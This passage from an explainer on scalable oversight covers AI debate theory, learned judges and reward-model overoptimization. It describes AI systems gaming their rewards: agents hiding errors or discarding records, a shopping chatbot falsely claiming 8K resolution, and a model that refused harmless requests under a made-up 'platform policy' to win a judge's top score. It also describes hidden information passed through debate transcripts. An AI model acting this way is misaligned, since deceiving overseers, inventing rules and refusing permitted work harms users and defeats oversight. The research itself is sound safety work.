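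Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two that worked from recordings of ordinary play. All three used GPT-5.4-mini and the same rules for deciding a verdict.

| Judge | Reached a verdict | Matched the human label | Matched it on conflict criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording once | 56% | 33% | 17% |
| Searches the recording | 54% | 40% | 17% |
| Joins the game | 92% | 70% | 96% |

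These figures count a finding of insufficient evidence as a mismatch, which explains much of the gap. If each judge reached verdicts as often on the human-labeled cases as it did overall, the judge that joined the game was right in about 76% of the cases it decided, and the judge that searched the recording in about 75%. On that estimate, joining the game hardly made the verdicts more accurate, but it produced the evidence needed to reach them. This evidence was especially useful for finding failures. The judge that joined the game identified 60% of the failures that people had labeled, compared with 32% for the judge that searched the recording and 8% for the one that read it once.

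The method matched only 33% of the human labels on criteria about memory. Those verdicts depend on events scattered through a long history, and a new situation doesn't help a judge find them. The experiment also covers only one game with one family. Testing all 32 criteria took about 21 minutes, while a designer needed roughly an hour. That is practical for checking a new version of a game but slow for scoring every output in a training run. A predictor trained on this judge's verdicts would be much faster, but if a recording contained no quarrel, it could only output the average verdict for similar characters.

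## Do the proofs about debate hold when the judge is a learned model?

Experiments with trained debaters show what debate adds for particular models and tasks. Theorists have treated the judge as an algorithm and proved strong results about how much debate could add if the debaters argued perfectly. Their proofs help show which parts of a debate a learned model could replace.

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems seem to need exponential time, or roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit input.

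In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE after hearing two debaters who play optimally. A judge working alone can decide only problems in P, which are solvable in polynomial time. With one advocate, the judge can decide problems in NP, where checking a solution is easy but finding one may be hard. Each further turn for an opponent or the advocate probably lets the judge decide more problems, and a polynomial number of turns is enough for any problem in PSPACE.

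For example, suppose one debater, Alice, claims that exactly 312 of the 48,210 records in a customer database are malformed, and the judge has time to look at only one record. Alice must state the count for each half of the database, and the two counts must add up to 312. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After at most 16 rounds, a single record is left, and the judge looks at it. If her total is right, she can give correct counts throughout, so Bob never has a false one to pick. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes among all numbers of up to *n* bits. For *n* = 100, the judge does some addition in each of about 100 rounds and then tests whether one number is prime.

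Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, instead of the whole debate, the judge needs to read only log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, where *m* is the number of logic gates in a circuit that does the judge's original work. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits. They give a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, but that is roughly the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input, and harder judging takes somewhat more.

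### Why a small predictor could not match a perfect debate

These results have a consequence for a predictor that skips the debate. It follows from the 2018 theorem and standard definitions:

1. Take a PSPACE-complete problem, which is one that every other PSPACE problem translates into in polynomial time. Choose a judge for which the verdict of an optimal debate is always the right answer.
2. Suppose that for every input length *n* there is a predictor that reads only the input and always outputs this verdict, and that its size grows only polynomially with *n*.
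3. A neural network of polynomial size, with numbers stored to limited precision, is equivalent to a polynomial-size circuit. P/poly is the class of problems that such circuits can solve, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length.
4. The PSPACE-complete problem is therefore in P/poly, and so is every other problem in PSPACE.

Complexity theorists widely believe that this conclusion is false. It would mean, for example, that debates of two statements could settle everything that longer debates can. But results of this kind are hard to prove. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best lower bound for an explicit problem in NP as of February 2026 was only about 5*n* gates. The argument against the predictor therefore depends on a common but unproven belief.

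The proof does not rule out replacing the judge with a learned model. The judge runs in polynomial time, so a network of polynomial size can compute the same verdicts if it can read the debate. Irving and colleagues proposed this replacement to save human time. Their reward predictor would judge most of the debates, and a developer could test it by showing the same debates to a person. They expected it to need less training data than the debaters because they assumed that judging is easier than debating.

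They also tried a learned judge on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, an honest one defending the right digit and a liar defending a wrong one, took turns revealing pixels to the network. They chose each pixel by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge. The judge then chose the right digit for 88.9% of images, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The remaining errors were concentrated on a few digits, because it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A liar could therefore exploit particular weaknesses of the learned judge even against an honest opponent.

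The PSPACE argument also rules out only small predictors that are right on every possible input, including inputs designed to be as hard as possible. A developer needs a predictor that is right on the migrations agents actually submit, and most of those may be easy.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If Alice, Bob and the judge are neural networks of ordinary size, and they use nothing from outside the case file, one larger network can run all three internally and output the verdict. A polynomial-size predictor of their debates therefore always exists, but it would save no computation, and training on verdicts alone might not produce it. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", because they do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

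### Checking one disputed step

In the debate about primes, an honest Alice may have to count the primes among 10³⁰ numbers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Their setting is a plan written in ordinary language, in which some steps call for human judgment. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan tells the model to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment. The simplest version of the debate works like this:

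1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. Where the plan calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob goes through the steps and points to one that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, by putting the question to a person if it is a matter of judgment. If the step is right, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the plan himself. If every step is right, no objection succeeds. One human answer is therefore enough, however many steps the plan has.

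People don't always agree, so in a second version Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes. If she says a person has a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in a certain study, and Bob objects, the judge asks many people and checks whether the share who find one is close enough to 75%. The number of people depends on the plan's sensitivity, *K*. Shifting the probability of a yes by up to δ on every question changes the probability that the plan ends in a yes by less than *K* × δ. The number of people doesn't grow with the length of the plan as long as *K* stays the same, but with *K* = 1, the published procedure uses about 20 million human answers to settle one objection, because it has to detect errors as small as 1/600. A tighter analysis would probably show that fewer are enough.

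A predictor about as large as Alice has enough computing power to carry out the same plan, but it lacks the human answers. Even if it predicted each of 200 judgment calls correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get them all right only 13% of the time. Some errors won't affect the conclusion, but the predictor can't find out which of its guesses a person would reject. In the debate, Bob can pick out a doubtful guess and have a person make that judgment. The loss from skipping the debate therefore depends on how predictable the human answers are, as with any other new evidence.

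This protection fails if Alice and Bob have the same wrong idea of what people think, because Bob then has no reason to object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong. They also propose running the debate without human answers after training and having users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, which makes his silence a predicted verdict.

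The guarantee covers only the verdict. Alice can shift her probabilities by less than the judge's tolerance without losing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that these shifts can pass information about an unrelated matter to whoever reads the transcript. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A developer who trains a judge on such transcripts would also train it on the hidden information.

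### When a reward model answers instead of a person

Asking people to answer even just the disputed questions may be too slow for training, so a developer might let a reward model answer them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) warn that reward models are likely to be flawed because they learn human judgments from a limited number of samples. Their theorem allows for answers that vary at random, provided the plan as a whole reaches the right conclusion more than two-thirds of the time. They leave open whether debate still works when the judge is simply wrong on some questions, either random ones or the worst possible ones.

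The definition of *K* partly answers this question. Suppose *K* = 1 and the reward model's probability of answering yes is within 0.1 of the human probability on every question. If a plan reaches the right conclusion more than two-thirds of the time with human answers, it does so more than 56% of the time with the reward model's answers. Repeating the plan and taking a majority vote would recover the right conclusion.

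But this condition applies to the reward model's largest error, so a low average error isn't enough. The guarantee no longer holds if the reward model is confidently wrong about a single question, such as whether 03/04/2021 in a British customer's record means March 4. The verdict depends on one disputed step, so if Alice knows about the error, she can build her false conclusion on it and win when Bob objects. *K* can also be as large as the number of steps. For a plan with 1,000 steps and *K* = 1,000, the reward model's error would have to stay below about 1/6,000 on every question.

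The proofs still hold in one sense. If the debaters are accurate, the debate reaches the conclusion that the plan would reach if the reward model's answers replaced every human answer. But the debate does not correct errors in those answers. Human mistakes raise the same issue. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, requires a procedure to be safe despite both noise and systematic error in human answers.

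### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach its answer in far fewer steps, using learned shortcuts that people can't follow, and that the version for people may be too long to write. Recursive debate, as in the count of malformed records, avoids this problem because Alice states a few subclaims and expands only the one that Bob disputes.

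The method works only if Bob knows which subclaim is false. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. To know which claim to dispute, Bob would have to factor the number, and neither debater knows an efficient way to do that.

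Suppose Alice splits the disputed claim into ten in each of three rounds, and only one of the 1,000 possible final claims is false. If Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge checks a true claim, just as it would if Alice were honest. A better judge, human or model, doesn't help because the claim it checks is true. Obfuscation also emerged in earlier experiments with human debaters, and it is a problem for iterated amplification.

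### A predictor inside the debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first proposed in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers a few subclaims and a rule for working out the main answer from them.
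3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rule turns these into a new probability for the main claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, a person judges the claim she has picked, and the person's answer replaces the new probability in step 4.

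Alice also gets an opening reward, which is larger the more probability Bob gave her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, and ρ also describes how stable the argument must be. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the main claim may be off by at most ρ × ε.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that the migration converted the dates correctly. She offers three subclaims: the new dates match the invoices, they match customers' emails, and no order predates its customer's account. The rule is that the main claim holds if at least two of these do. All three are true, and a person can check any one of them. With ρ = 2, the opening reward has weight 1/4, the comparison in step 4 has weight 1/2, and the human answer has weight 1. The table treats the subclaims as independent and shows Alice's average reward for three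 ways Bob could play.

| Part of Alice's reward | Bob gives every claim 1.0 | Bob gives the main claim 0.4 and each subclaim 0.9 | Bob gives the main claim 0.4 and each subclaim 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening reward | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Consistency of Bob's estimates | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Human answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

In the middle case, subclaims at 0.9 imply a probability of 0.97 for the main claim, so Bob is penalized for having said 0.4. In the last case his estimates are consistent, but he is penalized when the person confirms the subclaim. His best option is to tell the truth.

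Now suppose Alice's claim is false and rests on ten subclaims that must all hold. One of them is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice gets no opening reward, and Bob's estimates are consistent. If she picks a subclaim and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says 0.9 is too high.

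Bob is a predictor inside the oversight process, since he makes estimates for many claims that nobody will check. His estimates have to be accurate because Alice can follow any of them down to a question that a person answers. Unlike in a random audit, Alice chooses which case to check, and she has an incentive to choose the one where Bob is most wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always secure a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of rounds before the human check, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.) An argument that rests on most of a large body of studies can be stable, because no single study decides it, but a long mathematical proof usually isn't, because one wrong step can ruin it. If Alice has only an unstable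 argument for a true claim, she may lose, so the method errs towards rejecting good work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the related concern that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if the invoices and emails take their dates from the same faulty table, they amount to one piece of evidence instead of two.

For a dishonest Alice, the proof shows that some Bob can keep her reward low without much more computing power than she has. But the bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The procedure for constructing Bob in the proof needs the correct answers, so a developer couldn't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training produces such a Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each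 update to Alice, so that she always faces a strong opponent. They leave the training experiments to future work.

The conditions also become stricter as debates get longer. When ρ = 2 and *d* = 1, the theorem guarantees that a trained Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if each of the two conditions holds in all but 0.25% of cases. With ten rounds, each condition can fail in only about five cases in a million.

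A person still gives the final answer in each debate, so the method saves time within a debate but does not reduce the number of debates that need a person. If a reward model gave the final answers, Bob would learn to predict the reward model, and Alice's best strategy would be to give the answers that follow from its judgments, even when those judgments are wrong.

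## What happens when a system is trained against the prediction?

A verdict predictor can be accurate on past work and still fail as a reward, because training changes the work it scores. In the migration example, 50 of the 1,000 past migrations failed visibly, and the predictor gives them 0. It gives 0.947 to the other 950, whose reports look clean even though 50 of them hide a failure.

Suppose the agents had two ways of handling a record that causes an error. In 900 migrations they logged the error and tried to fix it, which led to 850 sound migrations and 50 visible failures. In the other 100 they silently discarded the record. All 100 of these migrations produced clean reports, but only 50 were sound.

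| Method | Average predicted score | Share of migrations that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Log the error and try to fix it | 0.895 | 94.4% |
| Discard the record | 0.947 | 50% |

If the developer trains agents on the predicted score, the agents learn to discard every time, because discarding gets a higher score. Then 475 of every 950 clean reports hide a failure, up from 50. The reports look the same as before and the predictor still outputs 0.947, but the true pass rate is 0.5. During training, the average reward rises from 0.90 to 0.947 while the share of sound migrations falls from 90% to 50%. Researchers use the term "reward model overoptimization" for this pattern, in which predicted reward keeps rising after true quality has started to fall.

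Testing the predictor on held-out cases, which are past cases kept out of its training, would have given no warning, because the predictor was already as good on those cases as any predictor could be. Training the system against the prediction then changed the pass rate of clean reports, and the predictor's average squared error on those reports rose from 0.05 to 0.45.

Retraining the predictor on new verdicts would lower its score for a clean report to 0.5, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to discard records. An agent that logs errors would average 0.47, because some of its reports show failures, while an agent that discards records would still earn 0.5. The predictor gives both methods' clean reports the same score, so the reward depends only on how often a report is clean.

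Real agents can shift this far. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for their final answers on a search task, and the models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to over 99%.

### Rewarding what an evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a general theory of training on the judgments of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. Let *s* stand for everything that happens in a run, and G(*s*) for the run's true value to the evaluator. She sees only an observation, such as a log. From this she forms a belief about what happened and judges the run by its average value under that belief, written G_obs(*s*). A reward model trained on enough of her comparisons learns G_obs, so an agent trained against even a perfect predictor of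 her verdicts is trained to make its work look good to her.

The migration predictor never sees the opened files, so it is in the same position as Lang's evaluator, and its 0.947 corresponds to her belief.

For a policy (a way of acting, such as always discarding bad records), J is the average true value of its runs and J_obs their average apparent value. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the runs, counting zero for any run she doesn't overrate. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same for runs she underrates. Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

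- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the reference policy. The evaluator overrates the work more, and the work looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ and J are both lower than for the reference policy. The evaluator underrates the work less, but the work itself is worse.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It also assumes that one policy, π\*, is truly the best but doesn't look the best to her, while another, π_obs, looks the best but isn't. Under these conditions, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

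The reason is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Compared with π\*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger. Because this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, E⁺ must be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ must be lower, which is overjustification.

If a sound migration is worth 1 and a failed one 0, switching from logging errors to discarding records raises E⁺ from 0 to 0.47, which is deceptive inflation. It also lowers E⁻ from 0.050 to 0.026, because there are fewer sound migrations for the predictor to underrate. The switch therefore also meets the definition of overjustification, even though the agents do nothing to justify their work, so the definition is broader than the name suggests.

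### Hiding a failed installation

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The evaluator sees a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that the log shows any error, or add a command that suppresses error messages. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more.

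If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5). An evaluator who considers these equally likely would value the log at −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4, so hiding it looks 2 points better to this evaluator but is actually 1 point worse. The table shows average values for two settings, calculated from the paper's formulas.

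| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Apparent value | True value, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicion" is the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. In the 50% setting, the best policy is to install CUDA and log errors, but training selects the policy that hides them. With these values, training stops favoring hiding only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five-sixths.

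But making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator with 90% suspicion takes the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training selects an agent that tries to install CUDA anyway, because a visible error proves that it is hiding nothing. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers true value by 3.5 points.

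Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly about it. Apparent and true value are then equal for every policy. In the migration example, this evaluator would score a clean report 1 if the agent logs errors and 0.5 if it discards records. The case file doesn't identify the method, so a predictor can't do this from the file alone.

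### When modeling the blind spots helps

A developer who knows what the evaluator saw and believed can use that to interpret her feedback. If she approved a run because she thought the system had never tried to install CUDA, the developer can take her approval as support for stopping early rather than for hiding the error. Lang and colleagues ask when this knowledge is enough to recover her true values.

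Suppose D is a change to the values of some runs. If D averages to zero under her beliefs for every observation, she would give the same feedback with the values G + D as with G. The paper uses "ambiguity" to mean the set of such changes that rewards attached to individual states could produce. If this set contains only D = 0, her feedback determines the values of all runs up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

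In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. The true value of each is 11. If she thinks the cases are equally likely, her feedback is equally consistent with values of 111 for success with suppressed messages and −89 for success without suppression. An agent trained on those values would learn to suppress error messages, even though the developer had modeled her beliefs perfectly.

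The paper's other example has no such ambiguity. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message when it installs successfully. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped or that NumPy installed silently. But her feedback on other runs is enough to work out the value of stopping after Python. The value of a silent success is then the only unknown in her rating of this log, so the developer can solve for it.

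The researchers tested both methods with a simulated evaluator on four settings of these examples. Ordinary training produced a suboptimal policy in all four. Training that modeled the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three, but in the CUDA setting with 50% suspicion its policy still hid errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicts remaining ambiguity there as well. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. When there is ambiguity, some of the values that fit the feedback can lead to worse policies than ordinary training does.

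The repair also depends on knowing what actually happened, including any hidden error. In these experiments, the training program has that information and can apply the recovered values to it, but the migration predictor doesn't. A developer may learn exactly how much a reviewer dislikes missing rows, but using this in a reward still requires a way to count them.

A further obstacle is that nobody forms a belief about every detail of a long computer session. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief as a list of how strongly the evaluator thinks certain features are present. Suppose a reviewer cares whether a report's rows are complete and its dates are correct. If every report she sees convinces her of both or of neither, her ratings reveal only the combined value of the two features. A single report that she believes has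 complete rows but incorrect dates is enough to separate the two values. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every feature combination that can really occur can be produced by scaling and adding the combinations she believes in across all observations.

They also show that the developer's model of her beliefs doesn't have to be exact. It is enough for the model to be able to represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that her real beliefs allow, and to leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

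### Waiting until the outcome is known

A developer can also show the evaluator what happened before asking for her verdict, instead of modeling what she believes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution but see only a list of products, while the chatbot has a table of their features. Ordinary feedback comes right after the conversation, when the shopper knows only what the chatbot has told her about the television's features. In the method *RLHS* tested, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome, and the evaluator gives a rating after seeing both.

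The researchers scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training on immediate feedback from simulated shoppers, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

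They then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Ratings run from 1 to 5. The last column shows the regret rate, which the researchers measured by letting buyers keep or return the product.

| Feedback used in training | Rating right after the conversation | Rating after learning the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
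| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. A perfect predictor of those ratings would therefore have given almost the same scores to a chatbot that most buyers regretted trusting and one that served them fairly well.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, as long as nothing the chatbot tells the shopper can influence it. That makes the method more practical than waiting for real outcomes. But the simulation can still lack the facts needed to tell good work from bad. In the shopping experiments, simulated outcomes could reflect a table of true product features. A simulator that hasn't seen the new database could only predict how a typical migration turns out, and it would make the same prediction for an agent that logged errors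 and one that discarded records.

### Similar agreement, different results

In the examples so far, the evaluator lacks information. Overoptimization can also occur when the case file is complete, because training finds outputs that the predictor misjudges. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this measurable in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by training small reward models on the verdicts of a larger one. As outputs were optimized further against a small model, its scores for them kept rising, but the larger model's scores eventually fell.

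*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with language models as judges. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. The researchers collected about 164,000 of its scores on answers to general requests and used them to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges.

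The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81

so predicting 7 when the gold-standard score was 9 earned 0.95. This stage mostly taught them to produce well-formed verdicts.

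The researchers used each judge as the reward for training three small language models, then had the gold-standard judge score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new requests. The table lists several of the judges and gives their agreement with the gold-standard judge as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement on held-out cases | Gold-standard judge's scores for the trained models |
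|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Fell as training continued |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell as training continued |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold-standard reasoning | 85.99 | Failed to become high |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | Became very high |

Agreement didn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and one with the lowest led to very high gold-standard scores. With almost every judge, the trained models eventually earned close to the maximum reward of 9 from the judge they trained against, so the reward couldn't be used to detect reward hacking either. Larger non-reasoning judges led to a higher peak in gold-standard scores and a later decline, but training against any of them still ended in severe reward hacking. A penalty for moving too far from the original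 model, a common safeguard, didn't prevent it.

The held-out test had only 738 cases. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 has some feature that a judge greatly overrates. A sample of 738 has a 48% chance of containing no such answer, and one or two would barely change the agreement score. But training favors these answers. Suppose each round kept the highest-scoring of eight answers and taught the model to produce answers like it. If answers with the overrated feature always won, their share would rise from 0.1% to 0.8%, 6%, 40% and 98% in four rounds. Real training methods make smaller adjustments, but they push in the same direction for hundreds of steps. A larger test set of ordinary answers would help only if somebody noticed the rare errors in it and recognized that training would make them common.

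### How the models won the gold-standard judge's approval

Training against the reasoning judges appeared to succeed but failed in a different way. The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of the trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped helping users.

In one case, the model was asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. It refused, citing "platform policy", and wrote a line that falsely marked the end of its response. It then added a note praising the refusal as correct and made up a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and texts of a set length. The gold-standard judge accepted the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the model used the same strategy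 in all of them.

The gold-standard judge's instructions already warned against outputs designed to win high scores. The researchers rewrote them several times to target this strategy specifically, but the judge still gave these outputs high scores. The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's output to that of a stronger baseline model about 90% of the time. That result placed the model, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The other two trained models didn't do as well on the benchmark.

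These reasoning judges were excellent predictors of the oversight process. They continued to match the gold-standard judge on outputs quite unlike their training data, but they also shared its mistakes and rewarded a model for refusing harmless requests. The gold-standard judge needed no new evidence to avoid this error, because it had both the request and the answer, and any user would have noticed that the essay was missing.

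The judges and the trained models are small by current standards, and this particular trick might not work on a stronger judge. But the experiment would still measure the same thing with a stronger gold-standard judge. If the only check on a trained model is the judge whose verdicts shaped the reward, a model that has learned to mislead that judge gets the same score as one that has improved.

### What the reasoning traces and rubrics contributed

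Writing out reasoning was not enough to make a judge a good stand-in for the gold-standard judge. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold-standard judge's reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the gold-standard judge was only slightly lower than when it had been shown that reasoning (85.10 compared with 85.94). But the models trained against these judges showed the same reward hacking as those trained against non-reasoning judges.

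A likely explanation is that many rules give ordinary answers the same scores. For instance, "refusals score badly" and "refusals score badly unless a policy requires them" give the same score to every answer that doesn't mention a policy. The gold-standard judge's written reasoning shows which rule it was following, so a judge trained on that reasoning is more likely to match the gold-standard judge on unusual answers. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

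The length of the judge's reasoning also affected the results. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on short, medium and long reasoning by the gold-standard judge. The trained judges' own reasoning averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The version with the shortest reasoning led to the most severe reward hacking. The medium version did better, but only the version with the longest reasoning led to the very high gold-standard scores.

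The gold-standard judge also wrote rubrics, or checklists, for individual requests, and a non-reasoning judge used them both in its own training and when it supplied rewards. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but a trained one's only from 87.82 to 89.72, and they didn't prevent reward hacking. A rubric written from the request alone can list what a good essay on habits should cover, but it can't show how the gold-standard judge will react to a claim that essays are forbidden, because nobody had made that claim when the judge wrote the rubric.

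The extra fidelity takes a lot of compute because a reasoning judge has to write out its reasoning for every answer the model produces during training. Liu and colleagues used four machines to train the model and another four to run the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Using a reasoning judge therefore gives up much of the speed that made a predictor attractive.

### Two predictors of test results

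The reward models in *SWE-RM* predict whether a coding agent's work will pass tests, so their errors are easier to measure. *SWE-RM* compares two early versions, A and B, that were almost equally good at choosing the best of many attempts. Choosing with A raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 percentage points, and choosing with B raised it by 4.5. When each version was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, but the run with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

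Choosing the highest-scoring attempt tests only whether a predictor gives its top score to a correct attempt, but reinforcement learning uses all the scores. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a migration, two correct and two failed, and two predictors score them as follows.

| Attempt | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Failed | 0.2 | 0.7 |
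| Failed | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both predictors give their highest score to a sound migration. But predictor 2's scores average 0.6, so if training rewards each attempt by how far its score is above the group's average, it discourages one of the sound migrations and encourages one of the failures.

AUC reflects this difference. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success gets the higher score. Predictor 1 ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Predictor 2 ranks two correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The AUCs of versions A and B differed by 0.095, even though they did almost equally well at choosing the best attempt.

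The versions also differed in calibration. A well-calibrated predictor's scores match actual success rates, so about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed. The developers measured calibration error by sorting scores into ten bands and averaging the gaps between each band's average score and its success rate, with more weight on bands with more attempts. Version A's error was about a third of version B's. The migration predictor's calibration error on clean reports rose from 0 on past cases to 0.447 after training, although its scores never changed.

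A reward model needs to separate good work from bad as well as be right on average. *SWE-RM* includes a mathematical argument that a perfectly calibrated reward model leaves the average training update unbiased, but this is not true in general. A predictor that gives 0.9 to all 1,000 past migrations is perfectly calibrated, because 900 of them are sound. But it gives every agent the same reward, so training on it can't favor sound migrations over failed ones, whereas training on the true verdicts would.

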